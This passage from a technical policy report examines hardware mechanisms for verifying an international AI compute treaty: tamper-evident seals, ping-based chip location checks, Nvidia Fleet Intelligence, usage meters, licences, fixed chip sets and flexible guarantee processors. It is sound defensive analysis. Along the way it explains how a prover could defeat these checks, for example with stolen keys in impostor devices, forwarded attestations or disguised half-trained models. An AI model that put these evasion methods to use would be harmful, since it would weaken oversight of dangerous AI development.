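Tamper-proof hardware would prevent interference altogether, but nobody has shown that an accelerator can meet that standard against a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against state-level attackers among the open challenges. For states, Ansari prefers the lower standard of tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals on nuclear material and return to check them. A broken seal calls for an explanation even if nothing is missing. For weaker adversaries, Ansari considers it enough that cheating costs more than compliance.

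The lower standard fits a treaty well, because its parties mainly need to know when another party has started to cheat. It also suits the recent attacks, which use an interposer. An interposer leaves no mark in an attestation, and the prover could remove it before an inspection, but installing it requires opening the server, which a good seal on the casing would reveal.

The analogy is weaker on timing. The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, which is months for some materials. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 accelerators can perform 10^25 operations in about three days. If an inspector finds a broken seal a month later, the cluster may already have trained a forbidden model, which the prover can copy anywhere. Seals on large clusters would have to report an opening within hours, so they would need their own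 electronics and secret keys. Small clusters leave more time, because 1,000 accelerators would take most of a year to do the same work.

Tamper-evident seals are also not enough to protect secrets, such as confidential tests that the verifier runs on the prover's machines. If the prover breaks a seal and reads the tests, the verifier can detect the theft but can no longer rely on the tests. The tests would need stronger protection, perhaps on separate machines that both sides guard.

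With those exceptions, tamper evidence seems the better goal. Building a casing that nobody can open and close again unnoticed is easier than building a chip that resists attacks from every laboratory, and it gives inspectors a clear task. It also requires a government willing to act on a broken seal. Because technicians open servers for ordinary repairs, the parties would need a procedure for supervised maintenance, or inspectors would soon be unable to tell suspicious breaks from innocent ones.

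### When an algorithm fixed in silicon fails

A verification chip might stay in service for many years and might outlast the security of its cryptography. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware often cannot switch algorithms, so the owner has to replace the chip if one becomes unsafe. For example, the off-switch design with 10,000 security blocks stores its public keys in memory that the factory writes permanently.

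The danger is greatest in the root of trust, because an attacker who can forge the signature that secure boot checks can make the chip accept their firmware. A similar flaw in AMD's chips required no advance in mathematics to exploit. According to the Unmitigated Risk timeline, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's signature check for microcode used an insecure hash function, so an attacker could load malicious microcode.

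A firmware update can sometimes add a new attestation algorithm, with the old key used to sign the new one. This works only while the old algorithm is secure. Once it is broken, a forger could sign a fake key, and inspectors would have to visit each machine to establish which key was genuine. The parties would therefore need to switch before the old algorithm is broken.

Current Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's Hopper GPUs sign attestations with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Intel (2026) advertises quantum-safe protection for its microcode, but that does not replace the keys that sign attestations.

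In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a new attack. Lattice cryptography underlies some of the main quantum-resistant replacements for current cryptography. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded that the attack does not break the US standards, though it expects the attack to improve. The attack does not target the elliptic-curve keys in today's chips, but it gives designers a reason not to commit a new chip to a single lattice algorithm. Signatures built only from hash functions are a more conservative way to check firmware, but they are larger.

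Other findings from the same week might affect deployed keys. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about current systems, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether those discoveries weaken attestation signatures.

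## Checking where chips are: ping-based location verification and Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

A genuine accelerator can send a valid attestation from anywhere with a network connection, so attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a request and times the signed reply.

Most research on location verification concerns smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips. A treaty could use it to check that declared chips stay at declared sites.

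### How a timed reply limits distance

Companies already use pings to check that data stays where the law requires, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The harder part is making sure that the reply is genuine. For an accelerator, the exchange would work like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock.
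2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its root of trust and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature.

The prover cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and the chip signs the answer so that no other machine nearby can answer for it.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes time T, the fibre between the landmark and the chip can be no longer than

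d = 200,000 km/s × T / 2.

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark by fibre. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Suppose a company declares that a cluster is in Singapore but has secretly shipped it to Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A request from Singapore and the signed answer from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip, so the company could not return the answer within 1 millisecond. A relay computer in Singapore would not help, because it would still have to fetch the signature from Beijing, although it could fool a website that guesses a user's location from an internet address.

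The company could instead delay an answer, so that a chip in Singapore appeared to be as far away as Beijing. Network congestion has the same effect. Delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow one is weak evidence of where it is. A verifier would send many pings and rely on the fastest answer. With several landmarks, it could draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

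Ping-based location verification fails if the prover has extracted the key from the accelerator, because a cheap computer at the declared site could then answer the pings in the accelerator's place.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a state that built a radio link could answer a ping within 1 millisecond from up to 150 km away. A treaty verifier should therefore use this larger distance.

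The time the chip takes to sign also affects the distance limit. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the verifier makes no allowance for it, the limit grows by 1,000 km. The verifier can subtract the expected signing time, but a prover that found a way to sign 1 millisecond faster could then place the chip 100 km beyond the intended limit. Cryptographers have designed protocols that reduce this problem. The chip combines the landmark's challenge with a secret number it has already committed to, replies at once, and signs a record of the exchange after the timing ends.

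### How precisely pings can place a chip

Published estimates of accuracy range from metropolitan to country level. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, estimates about 50 miles (80 km). An Nvidia official quoted in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) promised only accuracy on par with other internet services, which is enough to suggest which country a chip is in.

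A ping can place a chip within 32 km of a landmark by fibre only if the round trip takes no more than 0.32 milliseconds, so a landmark must be that close to the chip. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the number and placement of landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and that chipmakers could add the feature through a firmware update.

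A location check accurate to 20 miles can easily distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but not reliably from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, and it can't reliably distinguish two data centers in the same business park. A prover could move chips from a declared building to an undeclared one a few kilometres away without changing the result much.

A treaty could reduce this problem by putting a landmark inside each declared facility. A signal travels a kilometre of fibre and back in 0.01 milliseconds, so timing could in principle tie a chip to a single site. At that scale, the main source of error would be the chip's own response time, since a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds would change the distance estimate by 10 km. The verifier would also need to protect the landmark, because a prover that could move it or copy its keys could fake the measurement. Still, a verifier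 with a list of declared sites needs landmarks only near those sites, while an export-control agency has to look for smuggled chips almost anywhere.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the largest existing system that might be able to verify where chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software to help data-center operators keep their GPUs running well, and made it generally available at no charge in May 2026.

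The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on temperature, power, utilization, errors and network links, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard. The agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia also says its GPUs contain no kill switch.

Fleet Intelligence also checks each GPU's identity. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent sends an attestation from each GPU to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. This works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper GPUs but does not attest to their identity, although Hopper chips can sign attestations for confidential computing. The limit seems to come from the product more than the chip, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export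 control battleground* describes a demonstration of ping-based verification on an H100, which is a Hopper GPU.

Fleet Intelligence's method of establishing location is much less clear. The Nvidia official quoted in The Star said the software would time communication with servers run by Nvidia, but neither the May announcement nor Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes such a measurement. According to the guide, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centers, states or countries. A new machine is unassigned until the operator chooses its zone, so an operator could label a server in one country as being in another.

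If Nvidia does time the connection, a treaty verifier would need to know which component answers. A signed reply from the GPU would locate the GPU, but a reply from the agent would locate only the computer running the agent. In that case, an operator could run the agent in Singapore and forward the daily attestation request to a GPU in Beijing, because nothing requires the attestation to arrive quickly. TEE.fail describes a similar attack, in which the researchers presented a GPU in a different computer as their own. Publishing the agent's source code helps outsiders check for this weakness, but Nvidia still controls the service that evaluates the results.

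On November 30, 2026, under pressure over smuggling, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be.

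The announcement turns an optional maintenance tool into a condition of doing business, but Voltgrid News notes that it gives no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. A sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts said the firm would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

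Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that such software can run at the scale of a large cluster. But this is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. The covered chips also belong mostly to customers who chose to install the tool, so the deployment is weak evidence of how well it works against an operator who wants to deceive it. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

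Fleet Intelligence would also make a treaty verifier more dependent on Nvidia, which runs the service that receives the data. Fleet Intelligence does not cover accelerators from Chinese firms such as Huawei. An inspectorate could use the same basic design, but it would have to run its own landmarks and receive signed replies directly from the chips.

### What pings cost compared with inspections

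Two studies provide most of the cost evidence. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated the price of a software-only system. An October 2026 study by CSET compared pings with in-person inspections.

| | IAPS, 2024 | CSET, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much would a ping system cost? | Do pings or physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar? |
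| Method | Cost estimate for a software-only system | More than 10 million simulated scenarios |
| Result | Probably under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years | Inspections did not beat pings in any scenario |

The IAPS estimate of $1 million is very low for this field. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, it comes to $10 each, compared with the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. Pings also need no extra chip area and negligible computing time. But the estimate covers an early system meant to help enforce export controls. A treaty system would need guarded landmarks, staff from more than one country and tests by experts trying to defeat it, any of which could cost more than the original network.

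Before comparing costs, CSET's researchers assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation, which included satellite positioning, estimates based on a chip's network connections, and pings. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

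Satellite positioning can locate a receiver to within metres, but it relies on signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timed replies are much less precise but harder to fake. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that video can also be faked, since an operator can stage a walkthrough or generate the footage with AI.

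As documented, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines an inventory tool with attestation, so CSET's judgment on inventory tools is relevant to it. It may not meet CSET's standard for pings unless its location data come from timed replies that the GPU itself signs.

Pings were probably cheaper than inspections in the comparison because checking one more chip costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running, whereas inspectors have to travel, enter the building and open or identify each server. Pings can also check every connected chip daily, while inspectors usually see only a sample.

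The result holds across a very wide range of assumptions about smuggling, but it should not be applied to treaties. A state, unlike most smugglers, might copy the keys of a few thousand chips into impostor devices. More pings would not expose these devices, because each one would respond correctly and on time. An inspector who opened the rack would see at once that it held a small computer instead of an accelerator. If a state cheated this way, inspections could easily find more missing chips per dollar than pings would.

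Even for export controls, CSET concludes the most effective system would probably combine pings with a few physical inspections. IAPS suggests using pings as the first check and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong. For a treaty, some inspections should also be random, since a prover with stolen keys would make sure nothing looked wrong.

### Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint

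Another response to stolen keys is to identify each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model, and a verifier could use measurements of those differences as the fingerprint. Tee and Happel proposed this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their proof of concept recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in "small-scale tests".

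The idea is promising because a fingerprint is much harder to move than a key. A prover can copy a stolen key into any computer, but to fake the fingerprint it would need another physical device that behaves like the original GPU. The method might also work on accelerators whose built-in keys the verifier does not trust.

However, a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence that the method would work for a treaty. Suppose two randomly chosen GPUs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking the same. A test of ten GPUs covers 45 pairs, so more than 99% of the time it would show no lookalikes. But a prover with 100,000 GPUs would have an average of about ten lookalikes for any chip it wanted to replace. To rule this out, researchers would need to test thousands of GPUs of the same model, and repeat the tests as the chips aged, changed temperature and received new software.

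The prover might also record a chip's fingerprint and replay it. To prevent that, each measurement would have to depend on a fresh challenge that nobody could answer from old recordings or by simulating the chip. The answer would also have to arrive quickly and after a predictable delay to be useful for measuring distance. Fingerprinting is therefore still a proof of concept, around readiness level 3, while timed pings with stored keys could be running within months on chips that already support signed replies.

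### What location data would add to a treaty

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious objection to using location alone for export controls, since customers can rent computing power from abroad. Under a treaty that limits training, an operator could break the rules on a declared cluster without moving any chips.

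Location checks help the verifier establish C, the total capacity of the known chips, in the accounting test C − V < L. They do not increase V, the part of that capacity confirmed as doing permitted work. They are still useful because every other mechanism has to be attached to the right machines. If inspectors seal a cluster or install network taps there, regular pings can show that nobody has moved the accelerators to an unmonitored building.

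Pings suit location verification because moving large numbers of chips takes time. An operator can switch a GPU from permitted to forbidden work in minutes, but moving 10,000 accelerators means transporting about 1,250 eight-GPU servers and reconnecting them. Daily or even weekly pings would probably detect a move of that size.

A chip that never replies is a harder problem, because it might be broken, in a warehouse, behind a firewall, on a network deliberately cut off from the internet, or at a secret site. IAPS notes that timed replies give little information about chips in shipping or storage. Verifiers can notice that a chip is missing only if they have a register of all the chips that should reply.

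When registered chips stop responding, the treaty could set a deadline for explaining why or presenting them to an inspector. The deadline should be shorter when more chips are unresponsive. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations, and 10,000 would need about three days. Inspectors could check a few unresponsive chips at their next scheduled visit, but they would have to reach a site with 10,000 almost immediately.

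## On-chip metering, licensing and networking limits: detailed designs without a governance chip

Timed pings can show that an accelerator is still at its declared site, but not how much work it does or which other chips it works with. Researchers have designed three on-chip functions that would help. A usage meter counts the chip's operations. Offline licensing stops or slows a chip when its signed permit runs out. A "fixed set" allows fast links only among chips approved in advance.

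Treaty planners already count on these functions. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on bandwidth or latency and three include licensing through firmware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" that relies partly on compute caps, licensing and fixed sets, though they concede that not all their mechanisms are ready to deploy. Ansari places on-chip metering at readiness level 2 or 3.

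### Counting a chip's work

Counting a chip's activity is easier than reporting it securely. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. To serve as a treaty meter, the chip would also have to store the totals where its owner could not change them, sign them with its secret key and send them to the verifier, who would add up the reports from all declared chips.

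The existing counters were made for debugging, so they are not secure against tampering by the owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log.

Designers must also choose what to count. Counting arithmetic operations would match the units of most proposed limits. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, prefers clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and a chip with several clocks can compare those clocks to detect tampering. But cycles pass even while a chip waits for data. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, 2.5 times the sustained rate assumed earlier, so a verifier that treated every cycle as fully used would overstate an honest company's work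 by that factor.

Monfared and colleagues also tested a way to estimate usage without trusting the chip. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh task, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A GPU busy with other work answers late. The delays revealed meaningful patterns of use in the team's tests, but the team offers them as rough indicators, not proof. A prover could hide its usage by keeping a few GPUs idle to answer the tests, and each test takes up computing time.

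Even an accurate count for each chip does not show which chips contributed to the same training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor for this, which would track how much computation went into each piece of data.

### Licences that run out

Petrie's 2024 design adds a permit to the meter and needs only a firmware update:

1. An authority signs a small file that names one chip and gives a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
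2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, its own identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number in memory that nobody can rewind, then adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It runs normally and subtracts cycles as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

The licensing is "offline" because the owner can carry the licence file to a chip with no internet connection. Under a treaty, the licences would cap C, the total capacity in the accounting test C − V < L, because chips could do no more work than their allowances covered.

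The size of each licence determines how much computing a chip can still do after the authority stops issuing licences. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts just under a week, in which an H100 could perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips with one fresh licence each could therefore perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for extra duties. A treaty would need much smaller licences and a rule against stockpiling them.

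The chip's hardware limits how small each licence can be. Petrie suggests recording each used licence by permanently changing a bit in the chip's fuse memory, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. With 100 bits and a service life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number whenever it needed permission and wait for the authority to sign it. This requires no permanent record, but every renewal depends on a prompt reply.

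Choosing who signs the licences is harder still. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, so that nobody can unlock chips with one stolen key. If the US and Chinese governments both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing, but if each signed only for its own chips, the licences would restrain neither. The firmware version is also weak for a treaty because the chipmaker signs the firmware that contains the lock, so a government with power over the chipmaker could order a version without the lock.

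### The silicon cost of 10,000 locks

A firmware lock is also a single target for a physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator instead. Each block generates its own random number, checks the authority's signature on it and controls a small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. Every block starts with no usage allowance when the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

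In the main version, the blocks hold only the authority's public key. They contain no secret to extract, so the key theft that let researchers forge attestations would not work.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block and takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks use 400 million, the 0.5% of an H100's transistors mentioned earlier. If the price of a $30,000 accelerator rose in proportion, the blocks would add $150. But the 0.5% counts only transistors and leaves out most of what would make the design expensive.

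The blocks' share of chip area differs somewhat from this figure, because the memory cells that fill much of a GPU pack more tightly than logic. Wiring takes extra space, since the chip has to collect a number from every block and deliver a licence back to it. The blocks also draw power, and those in the data path can delay the data. Petrie would put them where a small delay would not slow the chip, but concedes that they could complicate the physical layout.

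Manufacturing adds other problems. Chipmakers often salvage a defective chip by switching off the faulty part. If the factory could switch off a faulty security block and leave the circuits it guards running, an attacker might be able to do the same. The factory also has to test each chip before it is licensed, which requires test licences or a special test mode, and attackers might exploit a test mode. All of this takes skilled engineers, most of whom would have to come from the few firms that design leading accelerators.

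A prover could worry that the random numbers might be used to leak secrets. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so a chip with a hidden backdoor could send pieces of a secret model instead. With 128 bits from each of 10,000 blocks, a chip would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal, and 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes. At two renewals a day, the cluster could leak a terabyte in about a month. Petrie acknowledges that operators of data centers cut off from the internet may object.

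### Firmware soon or circuits later

The table compares the two routes. The times are Petrie's 2024 estimates.

| | Existing counters and firmware | Dedicated security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra silicon | None | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors, before wiring and protection |
| Chips covered | New chips and many already sold | New designs only |
| Time | 3 months to a proof of concept, 6 to a robust version, 12 to deployment | 2–4 years to reach new chips, and longer to replace old ones |
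| Main weaknesses | Forged counts, physical attack, firmware without the lock | A flaw shared by all blocks, a backdoor added before manufacture |

The firmware route is possible because, according to Nvidia's product brief, the H100's secure boot also blocks older firmware from loading. This route would suit a government regulating companies that mostly cooperate, but it offers little more protection against a state than the H100's existing defenses do. Ansari considers repurposed counters the weakest form of metering.

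Security blocks should be much harder to defeat, but Petrie designed them mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A hostile state is only the "ambitious" case, and it might know of a weakness in the cryptography or have people inside the design team. To reduce the cryptographic risk, Petrie proposes mixing blocks that use different cryptographic algorithms with some that use none. This would also limit the harm from fixing an algorithm in silicon, since breaking one algorithm would defeat only some of the blocks. The proposed defence against backdoors is to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips, but an altered chip would still be difficult to recognise.

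### What engineers have built so far

The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a licensing system already deployed. Customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip, which shows that a manufacturer can ship circuits that stay off until a valid licence arrives. It is weak evidence that such a lock would be secure enough for a treaty. Intel can tolerate a few customers defeating its lock to gain some extra features, but a state that defeated a treaty lock would gain the use of its whole cluster.

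Nobody appears to have built a licensing block or a tamper-resistant meter for an AI accelerator, even on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that engineers use to test designs before manufacture. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months. Two years later, Ansari's review still cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

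One component, a throttle that slows a GPU by restricting its memory system, has reached simulation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) models four circuits that do this. Ma and Forzani intended them for dangerous AI systems, but a licensing scheme could use them to slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. On a simulated Nvidia A100, cutting the main shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% and answer generation by only 3%. Adding delay to the same cache slowed generation more than prompt processing. The largest circuit needed about 10,700 flip-flops, the cells that store single bits, which is negligible on a GPU. In the cases they timed, the slowdown settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

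Training, like prompt processing, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. A smaller cache might therefore slow training but have little effect on how fast a model generates answers, which would be useful for an agreement that allows only inference. This is a guess, because the simulations covered only inference. Chatbots also have to process prompts, so a smaller cache could slow them too. The circuits include neither a meter nor a licence check, and Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip.

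### Fixed sets of chips

A networking limit controls how many chips can work together, regardless of what they are computing. In the fixed-set design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod and authorises each to connect only to the others. The chips use their roots of trust to check one another's identities, and shut down if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. Data moves at full speed within the pod but slowly between the pod and the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggested pods of about 128 chips, with an outside connection slow enough that a large training run would take, for example, 100 times longer.

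Alternatively, each chip could have an adjustable cap on its number of partners, which only a signed message from an authority could change. In either case, chips could enforce the rule by encrypting everything they send over fast links and giving the keys only to approved partners. Blackwell's NVLink encryption already provides part of the necessary hardware, but the operator decides which GPUs share a protected group, and a treaty would have to remove that control.

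Pod designs also have to allow for repairs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a 128-chip pod would have a failure about every 16 days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 a day. Not every failure requires a new chip, but the parties would need a way to admit replacements quickly without letting a prover enlarge the pod.

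O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to join separate pods by compromising only a few devices and using them as a bridge for the averaged gradients. Licensing doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker who wants to run 10,000 chips without licences has to unlock all of them.

A single pod could also reach a treaty's training limit on its own. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a pod of 128 chips would need about 226 days to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. A treaty with that limit would need smaller pods or a separate check on what each pod computes.

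### Training over slow links

Networking limits work only if large training runs need fast connections, and that is becoming less true. In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes, instead of exchanging gradients with other groups at every step.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that loosely connected groups of chips produced models about as good as those from standard training. The physical runs used on the order of 1,000 chips, and the results for larger clusters come from simulations. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model was trained this way across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, using 236 times less bandwidth than the usual method.

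Companies have commercial reasons to improve these techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that developers could spread a training run across several sites to use spare electricity at each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers had already trained several frontier models on chips in more than one data center, although a company can connect its own sites with far faster links than a treaty would allow.

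Public training runs over the ordinary internet remain much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models, which then included Grok 4. The largest published run that Rahman lists, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/140 of the estimate for GPT-5.

Rahman estimated that, with connections of 100 megabits a second, a distributed run of 10^25 operations would need about three times as much spending on hardware as a centralised one. That is far from the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart had in mind. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies.

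The same model suggests that very tight limits would still work, since the hardware cost was about 90 times higher at 10 megabits a second than at 100. Rahman dismisses bandwidth caps because no government could slow every internet connection that a hidden site might use, but inside a declared data center the verifier can inspect the cables. A pod that generated 100,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, would send only about 3 megabits a second. Long prompts, images and video would need more, and each exception would leave more bandwidth that could be used to send gradients. Rahman also assumed sites with no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, and larger pods would depend less on their outside links.

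A networking limit needs small pods, very slow connections outside each pod, and regular revision as training methods improve. Licences and meters are less vulnerable to training methods that tolerate slow connections, because a chip uses up its allowance at the same rate however slowly it communicates.

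## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: a checking processor sealed in with the accelerator

Meters, licences and networking limits each enforce one kind of rule, and engineers have to choose that rule before they know what a treaty will require. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would place a small general-purpose computer beside the accelerator. This computer could check compliance with many kinds of rules and load new ones later, and a secure enclosure around both devices would stop the owner from bypassing the checks.

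David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, devised the concept. The fullest account is a three-part report from April 2025, which the UK research agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states might come to trust the result.

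### The processor, the interlock and the enclosure

The small computer, called the guarantee processor, needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and secret keys for signing its findings. It should also be fast enough to repeat a sample of the accelerator's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that it match the capacity of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total. The design would be open source, and such a small processor would be far easier to inspect than a whole accelerator.

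In the most robust version, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through an "interlock", a gate that the guarantee processor controls. As in a fixed set, encryption limits the accelerator to approved partners, so the guarantee processor can identify which accelerators are working together. The interlock can also stop the traffic. This design would reduce the parties' need to trust the accelerator itself.

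The most promising place for outside firms to build an interlock is the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own NICs as a security boundary between cloud customers. But only part of an accelerator's traffic passes through the NIC. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and up to 900 over NVLink, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the NIC. To check the rest, the guarantee processor would have to read the accelerator's memory, and a skilled attacker might be able to fake those readings.

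### A training run checked against a limit

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and a company starts one on 10,000 H100s fitted with flexHEG. At the rate assumed earlier, they would reach the limit in about 29 days. The counting method in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would work like this:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
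2. As the accelerator works, its interlock adds up the local operations.
3. When the accelerator sends gradients to another, the interlock attaches a log of every accelerator that contributed to them and how many operations each had done.
4. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. If an accelerator appears in both, the interlock keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of the log is the most work that could have gone into the model. The guarantee processor can certify that the sum is below 10^25 without revealing the exact figure. Under a stricter treaty, the interlock would halt the run at the limit.

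The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 and passes it back. The total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Each entry takes about 29 bytes, so a log for 10,000 accelerators needs about 0.3 megabytes.

This method would expose a developer that split one training run into many small ones, because the log travels with the model. The developer might then export a half-trained model and bring it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the system could refuse any data whose digital fingerprint was less than, say, three months old. A run of 10^26 operations would then need ten stages, with nine waits totalling more than two years. Honest developers would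 also have to wait to train on fresh data, unless an auditor cleared it.

Step 2 is the weakest because the interlock cannot directly measure what happens inside the accelerator. It would have to rely on the code sent to the chip, the chip's power use or its built-in counters, which can be forged. The guarantee processor could repeat some calculations to check that the declared work took place, but this would not reveal undeclared work.

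Checking rules about how a developer trains a model, such as a ban on reinforcement learning, would require a much fuller record of each operation. At an estimated 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would generate 86 terabytes of records a day. No single guarantee processor could store or analyse that much, so the processors would have to share the work, and researchers have not yet developed reliable ways to do this.

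### Who can change the rules

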